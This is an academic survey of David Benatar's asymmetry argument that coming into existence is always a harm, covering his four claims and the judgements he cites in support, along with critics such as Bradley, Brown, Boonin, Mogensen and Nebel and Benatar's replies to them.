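# Benatar's asymmetry and the argument that coming into existence is always a harm

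## The argument as Benatar built it, 1997 to 2006

Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring people, or sentient beings in general, into existence. Its best-known contemporary defender is David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, who holds that coming into existence always harms the one who comes to exist. This claim is much stronger than the common view that some lives are too miserable to start, because it also covers lives that are happy on the whole. Benatar published the argument in 1997 in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* as "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence", and gave a fuller version in his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006).

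The claim faces a difficulty because harming people is usually understood as making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who never exists is not in any condition, good or bad, so there seems to be nothing to compare an existing person's condition with. If so, even a life of unbroken agony could not be worse for the person living it than never having existed.

Benatar sees two ways around this. One is to loosen the definition of harm, so that an event harms people if it is bad for them and the alternative would not have been bad. The other comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who pointed to people who say they would be better off dead. They need not expect a better condition after death; they may prefer not existing to going on as they are. Feinberg thought we can likewise ask whether never existing would have been preferable to a given life, even though the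 person exists in only one of the two alternatives.

Benatar answers that we should judge both outcomes by the interests of the person who exists in one of them. If a person exists and is in pain, we can say that the absence of the pain would have been good for that person's sake, even if only never existing could have prevented it. If a couple decides against having a child, we do not know who the child would have been, but we can still say that avoiding the child's pain is good, judged by the interests the child would have had. Benatar admits that this is a loose sense of "good for". He does not claim that people who never exist are better off, since there are no such people. He uses "better never to have been" as shorthand for saying that existence is bad for those who exist.

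All of this concerns personal value, meaning what is good or bad for someone, rather than impersonal value, meaning what makes the world better or worse. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) stresses that Benatar neither affirms nor denies that a happy new person might improve the world by raising its total or average well-being.

### The four claims

Benatar takes pain and pleasure as exemplars of harms and benefits of every kind, and makes four claims about them:

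1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless there is somebody whom the absence deprives.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two claims. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar calls the contrast between absent pain and absent pleasure the basic asymmetry. The following table applies the claims to some person X.

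| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

The table should be read across the rows. In the pain row, X's pain is bad and its absence is good, so never existing has an advantage over existing. In the pleasure row, X's pleasure is good for X, but its absence is not bad because there is no X to miss it, so existing has no advantage over never existing. Since the only advantage belongs to never existing, existing is worse.

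Benatar contrasts this with the method of "the cheerful", who look only at the left-hand column, subtract the pains of a life from its pleasures, and call the life a benefit if any pleasure is left over. We may learn something from that sum about how X's life goes, but we cannot learn whether existing was better for X than never existing, because the sum covers only the case in which X exists.

Benatar considers two ways to restore symmetry by changing the entries on the right. If absent pleasure were bad, we would have to regret, for X's sake, that X never came to be, which he thinks we have no reason to do. If instead absent pain were merely "not bad" and absent pleasure merely "not good", the table would understate the case for sparing someone pain. In the 1997 article, he gives the example of a child who would suffer and says that not creating that child is good, not merely "not bad".

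### Relative value, and why absent pleasure does not score zero

An obvious objection is that "good" is better than "not bad", so X's pleasures must have some advantage over their absence. Benatar replies by distinguishing intrinsic value (how good or bad something is in itself) from relative value (whether it is better or worse than the alternative). The entries for the absent states are relative. Calling absent pain "good" means that it is better than the pain X would have felt, and calling absent pleasure "not bad" means that it is no worse than the pleasure X would have had.

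Benatar holds that the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence if X never exists, because this absence differs from a missed pleasure in an existing person's life. An existing person who misses out on a pleasure has a neutral state of mind instead of a pleasant one, which is a loss. If X never exists, Benatar argues, there is no neutral state of mind either, because there is no mind. Pleasure is better than a neutral state in someone's life, but it does not follow that it is better than there being no one at all.

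Benatar later added that "pleasure is intrinsically good" can mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have pleasure. He accepts only the first. The second would give us some reason to create happy people, in addition to our reasons to make people happy, and he regards that view as a mistake most philosophers have avoided.

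He refuses to put numbers in the table for the same reason. Suppose X's pains are worth −*p* and X's pleasures +*q*. Absent pain is good, so let it score +*p*, and absent pleasure is neither good nor bad, so let it score 0. Existing then totals *q* − *p* and never existing totals *p*, so existing scores higher whenever the pleasures are worth more than twice the pains (*q* > 2*p*). On this scoring, the basic asymmetry sets a higher standard for a life worth starting, but many lives might meet it.

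Benatar rejects the scoring because a zero for absent pleasure makes present pleasure an advantage, and whether it is an advantage is the point in dispute. He also doubts that pains and pleasures add up in this way, since past a certain threshold of pain no amount of pleasure may compensate. That doubt would not be enough to show that coming into existence is *always* a harm, because many lives might stay below the threshold. The argument therefore depends on the pleasure row. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, grants Benatar this row for the sake of argument but finds it unclear why "good" should have no advantage over "not bad". Other critics have charged that the four claims are inconsistent.

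### A life with one pinprick

The effect of the pleasure row is clearest in the case of a person who lives for ninety years in utter bliss, apart from a single pinprick. On the scoring above, with the pinprick at 1 and the bliss at a million, existing outscores never existing by 999,999 to 1. On Benatar's comparison, coming into existence harmed this person. Never existing would have spared them the pinprick, which is an advantage, while the bliss is no advantage over never existing, because nobody would have missed it.

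Benatar accepts this result, which Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, singles out as remarkable. In its defence, he separates whether coming into existence is a harm from how great a harm it is. Here the harm is minuscule. He argues that since everyone agrees a sharp pain is a harm, there is no reason to deny that coming into existence is also a harm when it brings such a pain. If all lives were like this, the benefits to parents and others would easily outweigh the harm to the child. This makes the verdict less alarming in practice, but it is still odd that a million units of bliss carry no weight against one unit of pain when we ask whether the life was worth starting.

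Benatar holds that a life with nothing bad in it, not even the pinprick, would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. In that case the pain row is empty, and the pleasure row still favours neither side. Coming into existence is therefore always a harm, but not necessarily one, because every actual life contains some bad and any amount is enough to make coming into existence a harm.

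Benatar did, however, write in 1997 that the more the good in a life outweighs the bad, the less of a disadvantage existence is. Pleasures can apparently reduce the harm of existing but never cancel it. It is not obvious how they can reduce it at all if their presence is no advantage over their absence.

### The judgements in support

Laying the basic asymmetry out in a table would not persuade anyone who doubted it. Benatar says that the asymmetry strikes him as true, and his main positive argument for it is that it best explains four other judgements that most people already make. Three of them appear in the 1997 article, and the 2006 book adds the fourth. The names used for them below date from after the book.

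The asymmetry of procreational duties is that we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. Benatar's explanation is that the misery would be bad and its absence good, whereas the absence of the happiness would not be bad for anyone. He considers two rival explanations. The first is that we have duties to avoid harm but none to bring about happiness. He agrees that this would account for the judgement, but only for people who reject positive duties altogether, and most people who accept such duties still do not think we must create happy people. The second is that having children demands too much sacrifice from parents to be a duty. If that were the reason, we would have the duty whenever it required no sacrifice. Benatar thinks we would not, because the interests of a merely possible person give us no strong moral reason to create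 that person.

The *prospective beneficence asymmetry* is that it is strange to give the benefit to a child as a reason for having it, but not strange to decide against having a child because it would suffer. Benatar argues that if absent pleasures were bad even when they deprived no one, it would make sense to have a child for the child's own sake, and many people would have a strong moral reason to have more children than they do.

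The *retrospective beneficence asymmetry* concerns regret for a child's sake. Parents of a child whose life is wretched can regret, for the child's sake, having brought the child into existence. People who never had children may grieve too, but for themselves, because they missed out on bearing and raising children. They cannot regret it for the child's sake. Benatar's explanation is that the child never exists. He denies that the reason is our not knowing who the child would have been, since we can feel sorry that an existing person missed out on a benefit even if we don't know who that person is.

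*The asymmetry of distant suffering and absent happy people.* We are sad for people suffering in a far-off country, but when we learn that an island is uninhabited, we are not sad for the happy people who might have lived there. Similarly, we do not mourn the absence of happy Martians, but we would regret it if Martians existed and were suffering. One could object that we do not rejoice over the pain that possible people are spared either, so our attitudes are more even than Benatar supposes. Benatar replies that joy is the wrong test. Distant suffering does not usually overcome us with melancholy, but we do regret it, and the opposite of regrettable is welcome. He thinks that if someone asked us whether the absence of suffering on Mars was a good thing, we would say yes.

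This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the judgements it starts from and on how weak the alternatives are. Benatar acknowledges that wide agreement does not show that the asymmetry is true, and says that an argument has to stop somewhere. He also accepts that his argument will not persuade utilitarians who want as much happiness in the world as possible, and who may well see an empty island as a missed opportunity. He thinks they are wrong to value people as vessels for happiness, when happiness matters because it is good for people. But someone who thinks that a happy life is even slightly worth creating already rejects part of the evidence for the asymmetry.

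### Sick and Healthy

Benatar uses an analogy to explain how a pleasure can be good for the person who feels it without being an advantage over never existing. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks the ability to recover quickly but never falls ill. This ability is good for Sick, who would be worse off without it, but it is no advantage over Healthy, who never needs it. Sick's illnesses, however, are a disadvantage compared with Healthy. It is therefore always better to be Healthy, and Benatar holds that never existing is preferable to existing for much the same reason.

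Benatar also uses the analogy to argue against the scoring rule. If Sick's capacity for quick recovery gets a positive number and Healthy's lack of it gets a zero, the rule implies that it is better to be Sick whenever quick recovery prevents more than twice the suffering that Sick actually endures. That is plainly false, and Benatar concludes that the rule is also mistaken when applied to existence.

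How much this proves depends on whether pleasure resembles a quick recovery. Recovery is valuable only as a means, because it cuts an evil short, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar knows this, but replies that he had no choice, because both people in an analogy must exist, and an existing person who lacks something good in itself is always deprived. Only the absence of an instrumental good can therefore represent an absence that deprives no one. The explanation is fair, but it means that the analogy cannot show that the same is true of things that are good in themselves. In the book he says that readers need not take the analogy as proof that absent pleasure is "not bad", which he considers already established. In *Every Conceivable Harm* he describes it as at most a further argument and at least an illustration, and it is safest to treat it as the latter.

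### How bad, and from harm to wrong

The asymmetry shows at best that coming into existence is a harm, however slight. A second argument in the book, which does not depend on the asymmetry, is meant to show that the harm is serious. Benatar contends that human lives are much worse than people think. We remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, we get used to misfortune, and we measure our lives against other people's, so we overlook the troubles everyone shares, such as hunger, tiredness and being too hot or too cold. He argues that life goes badly whether we judge it by pleasure and pain, by the satisfaction of desires or by a list of objective goods. He also argues that the quality of a life depends on more than its good minus its bad. A life with 15 units of good and 5 of bad may reasonably seem preferable to one with 70 of good and 50 of unbearable bad, although the second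 has the larger surplus. Readers who reject the asymmetry could still conclude from this second argument that existence harms everyone who has it, but they would need to agree that even the best lives are very bad. That is a large factual claim, and people's own reports of their happiness do not support it, so the argument depends heavily on Benatar's case against those reports.

Benatar needs this second argument to get from harm to wrongdoing. As Yoshizawa notes, the interests of others could outweigh a minor harm to the child, so "always a harm" does not lead directly to "wrong to procreate". In the book's fourth chapter, Benatar weighs the harm against what people would give up by not having children. They could still have sex, using contraception, and could still raise children, at least while there are children to adopt, though adoption has its own burdens. They would lose the chance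 to have genetic offspring. This is a real loss, but serving one's own interests does not usually justify inflicting significant harm on someone else, and Benatar believes he has shown the harm to be great.

Benatar considers the objection that most people are glad to be alive, so prospective parents might reasonably presume that their child will be too. He replies that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, and that we would not accept slaves' contentment as a justification of slavery. He also considers the objection that a duty not to have children is too demanding. He answers that most of us already place that duty on couples whose children would suffer terribly, and childlessness is no easier for them than for anyone else. The difference is how bad the child's life would be, and he thinks all lives are bad enough for the duty to apply.

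The abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for *Better Never to Have Been* lists among the book's conclusions that procreation is always wrong. In the chapter itself, Benatar adds that even if he is mistaken about a duty not to procreate, it is still preferable not to have children. He understands the duty as a moral one, which does not by itself call for a ban. To enforce a ban, the state would have to police people's private lives and force abortions on unwilling women, and he thinks these consequences make a powerful case for keeping a legal right to have children.

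## The first critics and Benatar's replies, 2007 to 2019

Philosophers began to answer *Better Never to Have Been* within about a year. In 2007 Len Doyal argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that even if existence always brings harm, it can be rational to gamble that future children will be better off existing, and Benatar replied in the same journal. Most later critics attacked the asymmetry itself. Some argued that Benatar's four claims contradict one another, and others that the asymmetry is false or that the judgements he cites to support it have other explanations. Benatar answered eight of these critics in *Still Better Never to Have Been* (2012) and several more in *Every Conceivable Harm*.

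### "Good" and "better"

Benatar says that a person's pleasures are good, that the absence of those pleasures is not good if the person never exists, and that the pleasures are still no better than that absence. Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, argues that these three claims are inconsistent because of what "good" and "better" mean. Philosophers have defined "good" in terms of "better" in two main ways, and Bradley derives a contradiction from the claims under each definition.

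- *Albert Brogan and G. H. von Wright:* something is good if it is better than its own absence. If X's pleasure is good, it follows at once that it is better than its absence, which Benatar denies.
- *Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa:* something is good if it is better than some indifferent state. X's pleasure is good, so it is better than some indifferent state. The absence of pleasure is not good, so it is not better than any indifferent state. X's pleasure must therefore be better than its absence, and Benatar denies this too.

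Chisholm and Sosa also count two states as equal in value when neither is better than the other. Benatar presumably does not think that absent pleasure is better than pleasure, so on this definition the two are equal. But absent pleasure is not good, so pleasure is not good either, which contradicts Benatar's second claim.

Benatar can point out that he denies the advantage of pleasure only when the person never exists. Bradley considers two ways this might help. One is to say that the absent pleasure of someone who never exists has no value at all, not even zero. One thing can be better than another only if both have a value, so pleasure would not be better than its absence. Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, reads Benatar this way. The reason for denying the absence any value is that it is not a state of any person, but the same is true of absent pain. If absent pain has no value either,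 it cannot be better than pain, and never existing loses its advantage. Benatar does not seem to want this reply in any case, since he describes both absences as intrinsically neutral, as Lohmar points out in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*.

The other possible reply is that pleasure and its absence are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Bradley objects, first, that there seems to be no reason, apart from saving the asymmetry, why pain should be comparable with its absence while pleasure is not. Second, it is hard to see what separate scale could measure the value of absences. Third, if absent pain and absent pleasure are comparable with each other, as pleasures and pains are, then a chain of comparisons links pleasure to its absence.

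The last of these objections fails, because pleasure and never existing could each be better than pain and still be incommensurate with each other. Similarly, a poet and a composer may each be more gifted than some hack writer even if we can't rank the poet against the composer. The objection that the comparison is arbitrary is harder to answer, and it matters for the later philosophers who have developed this response to Benatar.

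In his reply to Brill, Benatar separated two senses of "pleasure is intrinsically good", which also removes Bradley's contradiction. He accepts the sense that concerns only beings who exist. In that sense, pleasure must be better than its absence within a life, but nothing follows about whether it is better than there being no life. But if we read "pain is bad" in the same restricted way, nothing follows about whether never existing is better than a life with pain. Benatar therefore needs "bad" to cover comparisons with never existing, while "good" covers only comparisons within a life. He can hold this without contradicting himself, but the meanings of the two words do not support it, so the support has to come from the four judgements.

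### Jemima

A second charge of inconsistency concerns how Benatar would rank three or more outcomes. Brown (2011), in *Better never to have been believed*, restates Benatar's view as two rules for comparing two outcomes from one person's point of view. We count both pleasure and pain if the person exists in both outcomes, but only pain if the person exists in at most one.

Brown applied the rules to a woman called Jemima, who might never exist, might live without pleasure or pain, or might live with only pleasure. Neither life contains pain, so by the second rule each is exactly as good for Jemima as never existing. But by the first rule, the life with pleasure is better than the one without it. These results contradict each other, because if both lives are exactly as good for her as never existing, neither can be better than the other.

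Benatar replied that this was not his view, because he thinks the blank life is worse than never existing. His reason is presumably that an existing person who has no pleasure is deprived of it. Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, accepted the correction and repaired the example by putting some pleasure into both lives:

- **N:** Jemima never exists.
- **S:** Jemima exists, with some pleasure and no pain.
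- **M:** Jemima exists, with more pleasure and no pain.

Benatar is indifferent between never existing and a life with nothing bad in it, so S and M are each as good as N and should be as good as each other. But M has more pleasure than S and no more pain, so M is better.

Benatar might say that S contains something bad, because Jemima misses the extra pleasure she has in M. S would then be worse than never existing. But Jemima could always have had more pleasure, so every life would contain this kind of bad, and no life could be what he calls neither a harm nor a benefit. He might instead say that we should be indifferent because the painless lives are incommensurate with never existing, rather than equal to it. This would remove the contradiction, because one life can be better than another even though both are incommensurate with a third option. But "exactly as good" is the more natural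 reading of what he wrote.

Some philosophers already doubt that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Brown replies that their examples depend on long series of small steps, such as one from two years of torture to an extremely long time with a sore fingernail. The Jemima case has only three options and doesn't depend on the size of the steps between them.

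The problem spreads when we add more people. Brown assumes that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The table follows Brown's example, in which nobody feels any pain, but with the amounts of pleasure raised by one unit to fit Benatar's correction.

| | Jemima | Kieren | Leanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | never exists | 1 | 2 |
| **World 2** | 1 | 2 | never exists |
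| **World 3** | 2 | never exists | 1 |

World 2 is better than World 1, because Kieren gains and each of the other two exists in only one of these worlds, without pain. Likewise, World 3 is better than World 2 because Jemima gains, and World 1 is better than World 3 because Leanne gains. Whichever world we choose, we should prefer another. Benatar's argument concerns only personal value, so he could resist this conclusion by rejecting Brown's step from what is good for each person to what is better overall, but the original problem with Jemima does not depend on that step.

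Brown also has a more general argument, which Benatar did not answer in his reply. Suppose that some lives, but not all, would be worse for Jemima than never existing. Brown thinks that at least one of the others must then be as good for her as never existing. We can imagine a better life than any given one, so some life is better than this one and therefore better for Jemima than never existing. Anyone who thinks that existence is sometimes a harm but never a benefit has to reject one of these steps. Brown prefers to say that existence is neither a harm nor a benefit, but admits a drawback of this view, which is that parents who create a miserable child do not wrong the child, even though they make the world worse and act wrongly.

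### Good for whom?

Even if the four claims are consistent, the third may be false. Harman argues that Benatar moves between impersonal and personal value. The absence of X's pain plausibly makes the world better in one respect, but to show that existing harms X, Benatar needs the absence to be better *for X*. If he means only that it is better impersonally, we have to weigh the good and bad of X's life against the good of there being no pain, which he refuses to do. Even if never existing were better on this weighing, we would know only that X's existence makes the world worse, not that it harms X.

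The philosopher David DeGrazia made a related objection in 2010. He argued that merely possible people have no interests, so there is nobody for whom the absence of pain could be good. He added that, in terms of impersonal value, the absence of benefit is as bad as the absence of harm is good. Christine Overall also took the third claim to make sense only as a claim about impersonal value, in a chapter of *Why Have Children?* (2012) called "Not 'Better Never to Have Been'". According to Stohr's *Christine Overall, Why Have Children?*, the book offers a moral justification for having children, but no more than two. Benatar replied to Overall in 2019 in "Not 'Not Better Never to Have Been'".

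Benatar had already answered the impersonal reading in the book, where he says that we judge absent pain by the interests X would have had. This addresses the charge that he mixes two kinds of value, but it strengthens another of Harman's objections. X would have had an interest in having pleasure as well as in avoiding pain, so if the absence of pain is good for X because the pain would have been bad for X, the absence of pleasure should be bad for X because the pleasure would have been good for X.

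Benatar treats them differently because of the judgement about regret, so evaluating the objection requires examining the four judgements and whether we need the asymmetry to explain them.

### Other explanations of the judgements

Harman thinks the asymmetry attracts us because we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to give people good experiences. If we decide not to create someone who would have suffered horribly, we have acted rightly and avoided something bad. It does not follow that the absence of that suffering is itself good, though this is an easy conclusion to draw.

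DeGrazia goes through the judgements one by one:

- *Duties to create people.* DeGrazia accepts this judgement. The difference may be a basic moral fact, as Jeff McMahan has suggested, or it may follow from our having stronger duties not to harm than to benefit, together with the value of reproductive freedom.
- *Having a child for its own sake.* DeGrazia rejects Benatar's judgement that this is strange. Once a child with good prospects exists, there is someone who has benefited. What makes little sense is to say that a child benefits from our decision not to create it.
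- *Regret for a child's sake.* DeGrazia is inclined to accept this judgement. If a miserable child exists there is a victim, and if no child exists there is none.
- *Distant suffering and empty islands.* DeGrazia accepts this one too, and explains it in the same way.

Benatar's main reply to explanations based on duties is that only the first judgement is about duties. The others concern what is good or bad for people, and something can be good for people even if nobody has a duty to provide it. This is a fair reply to Harman's proposal if her proposal rests only on the strength of our duties. It is less effective against DeGrazia, who gives separate explanations of the last two judgements and denies the second.

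Benatar also replies to explanations that depend on whether anyone exists to have interests, such as Rivka Weinberg's explanation of the difference in duties. Suppose we have a duty not to create a person called Sad and a duty to create a person called Happy. Violating the first duty creates someone whose life goes badly, while violating the second creates nobody. That favours the duty concerning Sad. But fulfilling the duty concerning Happy creates someone whose life goes well, while fulfilling the duty concerning Sad benefits nobody. Benatar asks why Weinberg considers only what happens when we violate the duties.

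One answer is that an act is wrong only if it has a victim, so we should ask who could complain if we violated the duty. Benatar would say that this already treats harms and benefits differently. It does, but the difference concerns when an act is wrong. Someone could accept that difference without agreeing that absent pain is good for people who never exist.

The view that we have weaker reasons to benefit people than to avoid harming them has its own difficulties, which Bradley (2012) describes in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*. Suppose we must create a person, X, and can give X either a life with 10 units of good and 9 of bad or a life with neither. The first life is better by one unit. Now suppose we can also choose not to create X, so that X's existence depends on our choice. If we count the happiness of such people at half its value, the first life scores 5 − 9 =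 −4 and the second scores 0, so the second ranks higher. The extra option has reversed the order of the two lives without changing either. We could avoid this by giving bad things more weight in every life, including the lives of people who already exist. But then we would sometimes have to turn down something that made our own lives slightly better overall, because it brought a lot of good and slightly less bad.

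Leaving questions of rights aside, Bradley concludes that we have as much reason to create a happy person as not to create an equally unhappy one. This undermines the first judgement Benatar appeals to.

### Boonin and the Lucky Child

Boonin (2012), in *Better to Be*, tries to keep all four judgements by combining two principles. The first treats pain and pleasure alike. If never existing would better serve a possible person's interests as a whole, the absence of that person's pain is better than its presence. If existing would better serve those interests, the absence of that person's pleasure is worse than its presence. The second principle is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make a choice if there will then be an actual person for whom that choice made things worse.

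Boonin's example is the Lucky Child, who would have 1,000,000 units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. By the first principle, existing is better for the child, so the parents do nothing wrong in having it. Not having it would be worse as judged by the child's potential interests, but not worse for any actual person, so that wouldn't be wrong either. Parents who had a miserable child, however, would have made things worse for an actual person. Boonin can therefore explain the difference in our duties without saying that coming into existence is always a harm.

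Benatar objects that the first principle is no use until we know when existing serves a possible person's interests. Boonin assumes that it does in the case of the Lucky Child, but Benatar thinks that no amount of pleasure makes it better for someone to exist, and nothing in the principle proves him wrong. Benatar is right about this, but it doesn't show that Boonin is mistaken. Benatar argues that his asymmetry best explains what we believe, so a rival explanation only has to do as well from assumptions that are at least as plausible. He can't claim that a million units of pleasure do nothing for the Lucky Child's interests in existing without assuming the asymmetry.

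Benatar's next reply is more successful. The second principle applies only to right and wrong, so it cannot explain the other three judgements, and the first principle conflicts with them. If it is worse for the Lucky Child not to exist, its parents have a reason to create it for its own sake, and they have something to regret if they don't. The first principle also implies that we should regret the absence of happy people from an empty island. Boonin could widen the second principle so that, when we compare existence with never existing, we care only that things are not worse for actual people. Benatar replies that this would no longer be a principle about what we should do, and that Boonin needs one to explain our duties. Boonin could perhaps combine the two versions, but he would then face another of Benatar's objections.

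This objection is that we could just as well adopt the opposite principle, that it is wrong to pass up a choice that would result in an actual person for whom we had made things better, which would give us a duty to create the Lucky Child. Boonin needs a reason to prefer his own principle, and Benatar suspects it would have to be that preventing harm matters more than giving benefits. He thinks this priority would itself lead to anti-natalism, given how much harm human lives contain.

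Giving pain priority over pleasure would make creating someone wrong only if the priority were strong enough or the person's life were bad enough. To make creating the Lucky Child wrong, each unit of pain would have to count for more than 10,000 units of pleasure. The figure might be far lower for ordinary lives, but Benatar needs his separate argument about the quality of life to show that. If Boonin must give a deeper reason for the second principle, Benatar must also give one for the basic asymmetry, which he defends mainly by pointing to what it explains. Boonin could defend the second principle in the same way.

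### One explanation or several

Benatar expects any rival account to explain all four judgements, and he counts it as an advantage of his own that it does so with one asymmetry. He made this point in reply to Thaddeus Metz, who had proposed that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Metz thought this explanation simpler because it refers only to the lives people would have, and not to facts about never existing. Benatar replied that the proposal merely restates our judgement about duties, and that his own explanation is simpler because it also covers the other judgements.

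Other things being equal, one explanation of the four judgements is better than four, but the judgements concern different matters (duties, reasons for having a child, regret and sadness) and may have different explanations. A critic can also reasonably reject one of them, as DeGrazia does. Benatar has a stronger reply when critics reject a judgement for a bad reason. David Spurrett argued that the first judgement is not widely held, since many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to have children. Benatar answered that those duties are owed to God or the nation, whereas the judgement is about duties owed to the child.

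It is also doubtful that the asymmetry explains all four judgements. Lohmar points out that the judgements about regret and distant suffering compare the pain of people who exist with the absent pleasure of people who do not. To test the asymmetry, we should compare absent pain with absent pleasure, and ask whether we welcome the absent pain for the sake of people who never exist while not regretting the absent pleasure. Benatar thinks we would welcome the absence of suffering on Mars, but we could welcome it because a world without suffering is better, not for the sake of any possible Martian.

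Benatar needs more than the asymmetry to explain our duties. In Brown's reconstruction of the explanation, Benatar must also assume that we have a duty to create people only if existing would benefit them, and that we may create them only if it would not harm them. But these assumptions imply that creating happy people is wrong too, since their lives also contain some pain. Most people who accept the judgement about duties think that having a happy child is permissible. Benatar can soften the second assumption by allowing the interests of others to outweigh a small harm, but he then depends again on his argument about the quality of life.

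Harman finds one advantage in Benatar's view. Suppose a woman has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will have a disease that causes some suffering and kills it at about forty. If she waits, she will have a different, healthy child. Most people think she should wait, but it is hard to say why, because the first child would have a life worth living and could not have existed without the disease. Benatar can say that she would harm the first child by causing its pain, and that its pleasures do not make up for this. But on the same grounds she would also harm the healthy child, whose life will contain some pain.

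## Critics who accept the asymmetry but deny the conclusion, 2019 to 2026

Benatar's early critics mostly tried to show that the basic asymmetry is inconsistent or false. From 2019, several philosophers instead granted the asymmetry, or something close to it, and argued that it does not imply that coming into existence is always a harm.

Most of these critics question a single step. Benatar says that never existing is better than existing in one respect (pain) and worse in none, and concludes that it is better overall. This follows if the other respects are equal, but not if they are incommensurate. Suppose that for some person careers in music and law are incommensurate because the work is so different, and that law pays slightly more. Music is then worse in one respect and better in none, but it need not be the worse career. Similarly, if pleasure is incommensurate with its absence when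 nobody exists to miss it, a small pain may not make existing worse.

### Greedy neutrality

The philosopher John Broome found this pattern in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, explains why this can't mean that the world is exactly as good as before. Suppose there is one person with a well-being of 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting outcomes would be equally good. But adding the second person at 6 is better, because that person is better off and the first is no worse off. Brown's Jemima case raises the same problem within one life.

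Broome therefore suggested that people who find such additions neutral should regard them as incommensurate with adding nobody. This removes the contradiction but has a surprising result.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | 5 | never exists |
| **Population 2** | 5 | 1 |
| **Population 3** | 4 | 4 |

Population 3 is better than Population 2, because it has more well-being and shares it equally. Population 2 only adds a happy person to Population 1, so it is not worse than Population 1. Population 3 is therefore not worse than Population 1 either. If it were, Population 1 would be better than Population 3, and therefore better than Population 2. Yet Population 3 differs from Population 1 only in that the first person loses a unit, which is bad, and there is an extra happy person, which is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it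 can "swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Broome thinks that combining something bad with something neutral must give a bad result, so he denies that adding happy people is neutral. Others, including Johann Frick and Wlodek Rabinowicz, accept that it is neutral and reject Broome's principle, which Frick calls the Decomposition Principle. Broome's view is attractive in this example because the first person loses something, and it is hard to see how a newcomer's existence makes up for that loss. Greedy neutrality is easier to accept within a single life, where the person who suffers the pain also enjoys the pleasure.

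### Davina

Mogensen applies the idea to a single life. Davina might never exist, or might live through two phases with the following levels of well-being.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | never exists | never exists |
| **E** | 1 | 1 |
| **F** | 5 | −1 |

By Benatar's reasoning, F is worse for Davina than D, in which she never exists. Never existing would spare her the suffering of F's second phase, and the bliss of the first phase is no advantage over never existing. E is a life of pleasure without any pain, and Benatar says we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. But F seems better than E, since its extra bliss more than makes up for a little suffering. If D is better than F, and F is better than E, then D is better than E. It would then be better for Davina never to exist than to live a life of pleasure without any pain, which Benatar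 denies.

Rhys Southan, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, points out that Benatar does not need greedy neutrality to escape anti-natalism, which he accepts. But without greedy neutrality, he must also say that the painless life E is worse than never existing. He could avoid the contradiction about Jemima by calling painless lives incommensurate with never existing, but he could not avoid this result the same way, because if D is better than E, the two are neither equal nor incommensurate.

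Benatar could avoid Mogensen's conclusion in several ways.

- *Deny that F is better than E.* We can shrink the pain in F to a pinprick and make the bliss as great as we like, so Benatar would have to say that no amount of pleasure makes up for any pain, even in the life of someone who already exists. This goes far beyond his view that pleasure cannot compensate for pain above a certain threshold.
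- *Deny that E is free of anything bad.* Benatar says something similar about Derek Parfit's example of a vast population whose lives contain very little pleasure and no pain. According to Draper, he replies that such lives would either be long and tedious, which is a kind of suffering, or short, which is also bad. Draper objects that we can imagine beings who often feel neither pleasure nor pain, and that a short life lacks goods but need not contain an evil. In any case, we can make E as pleasant as we like, provided that F is better still. Counting the missed pleasures of F as something bad fails for the same reason as in the Jemima case.
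- *Deny that "better than" is transitive.* Benatar could say that D is better than F and F is better than E, but D is not better than E. This would still give us guidance, since neither life is better than D. But E would be just as good for Davina as never existing, and F would be better for her than E and yet worse than never existing, which is hard to believe.
- *Deny the Decomposition Principle.* E and F could then both be incommensurate with D, while F is better than E. Benatar could keep his four claims, but he would lose the conclusion that coming into existence is always a harm.

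Mogensen recommends the last option and says that Benatar should give up anti-natalism along with the principle. This goes too far, because the argument protects only lives that are better than some painless life. Since a painless life can be barely better than neutral, these include any life whose pleasures more than make up for its pains, but not lives with suffering that no pleasure could make up for. Benatar can therefore still rely on his separate argument about the quality of life.

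### Conditional goods

Bradley had found no independent reason why pleasure, but not pain, should be incommensurate with its absence. Nebel proposed one in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019). He explores the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is incommensurate with never existing.

His explanation starts from desires that depend on a condition, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. If it itches and you scratch it, the desire is satisfied. If it itches and you can't scratch it, the desire is frustrated. If it doesn't itch, the desire is cancelled. Frustration is worse than satisfaction or cancellation, but the desire gives you no reason to want an itch so that you can scratch it.

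Nebel suggests that everything good for a person may be good in this conditional way, with the person's existence as part of the condition. A happy life satisfies these goods, a miserable life frustrates them, and never existing cancels them. A miserable life is therefore worse than never existing, but a happy life is not better. This gives the asymmetry a rationale. Knowledge and the use of our abilities are plausibly good only for those who exist, but the account is less plausible for agony, which seems bad in itself rather than because it frustrates some good.

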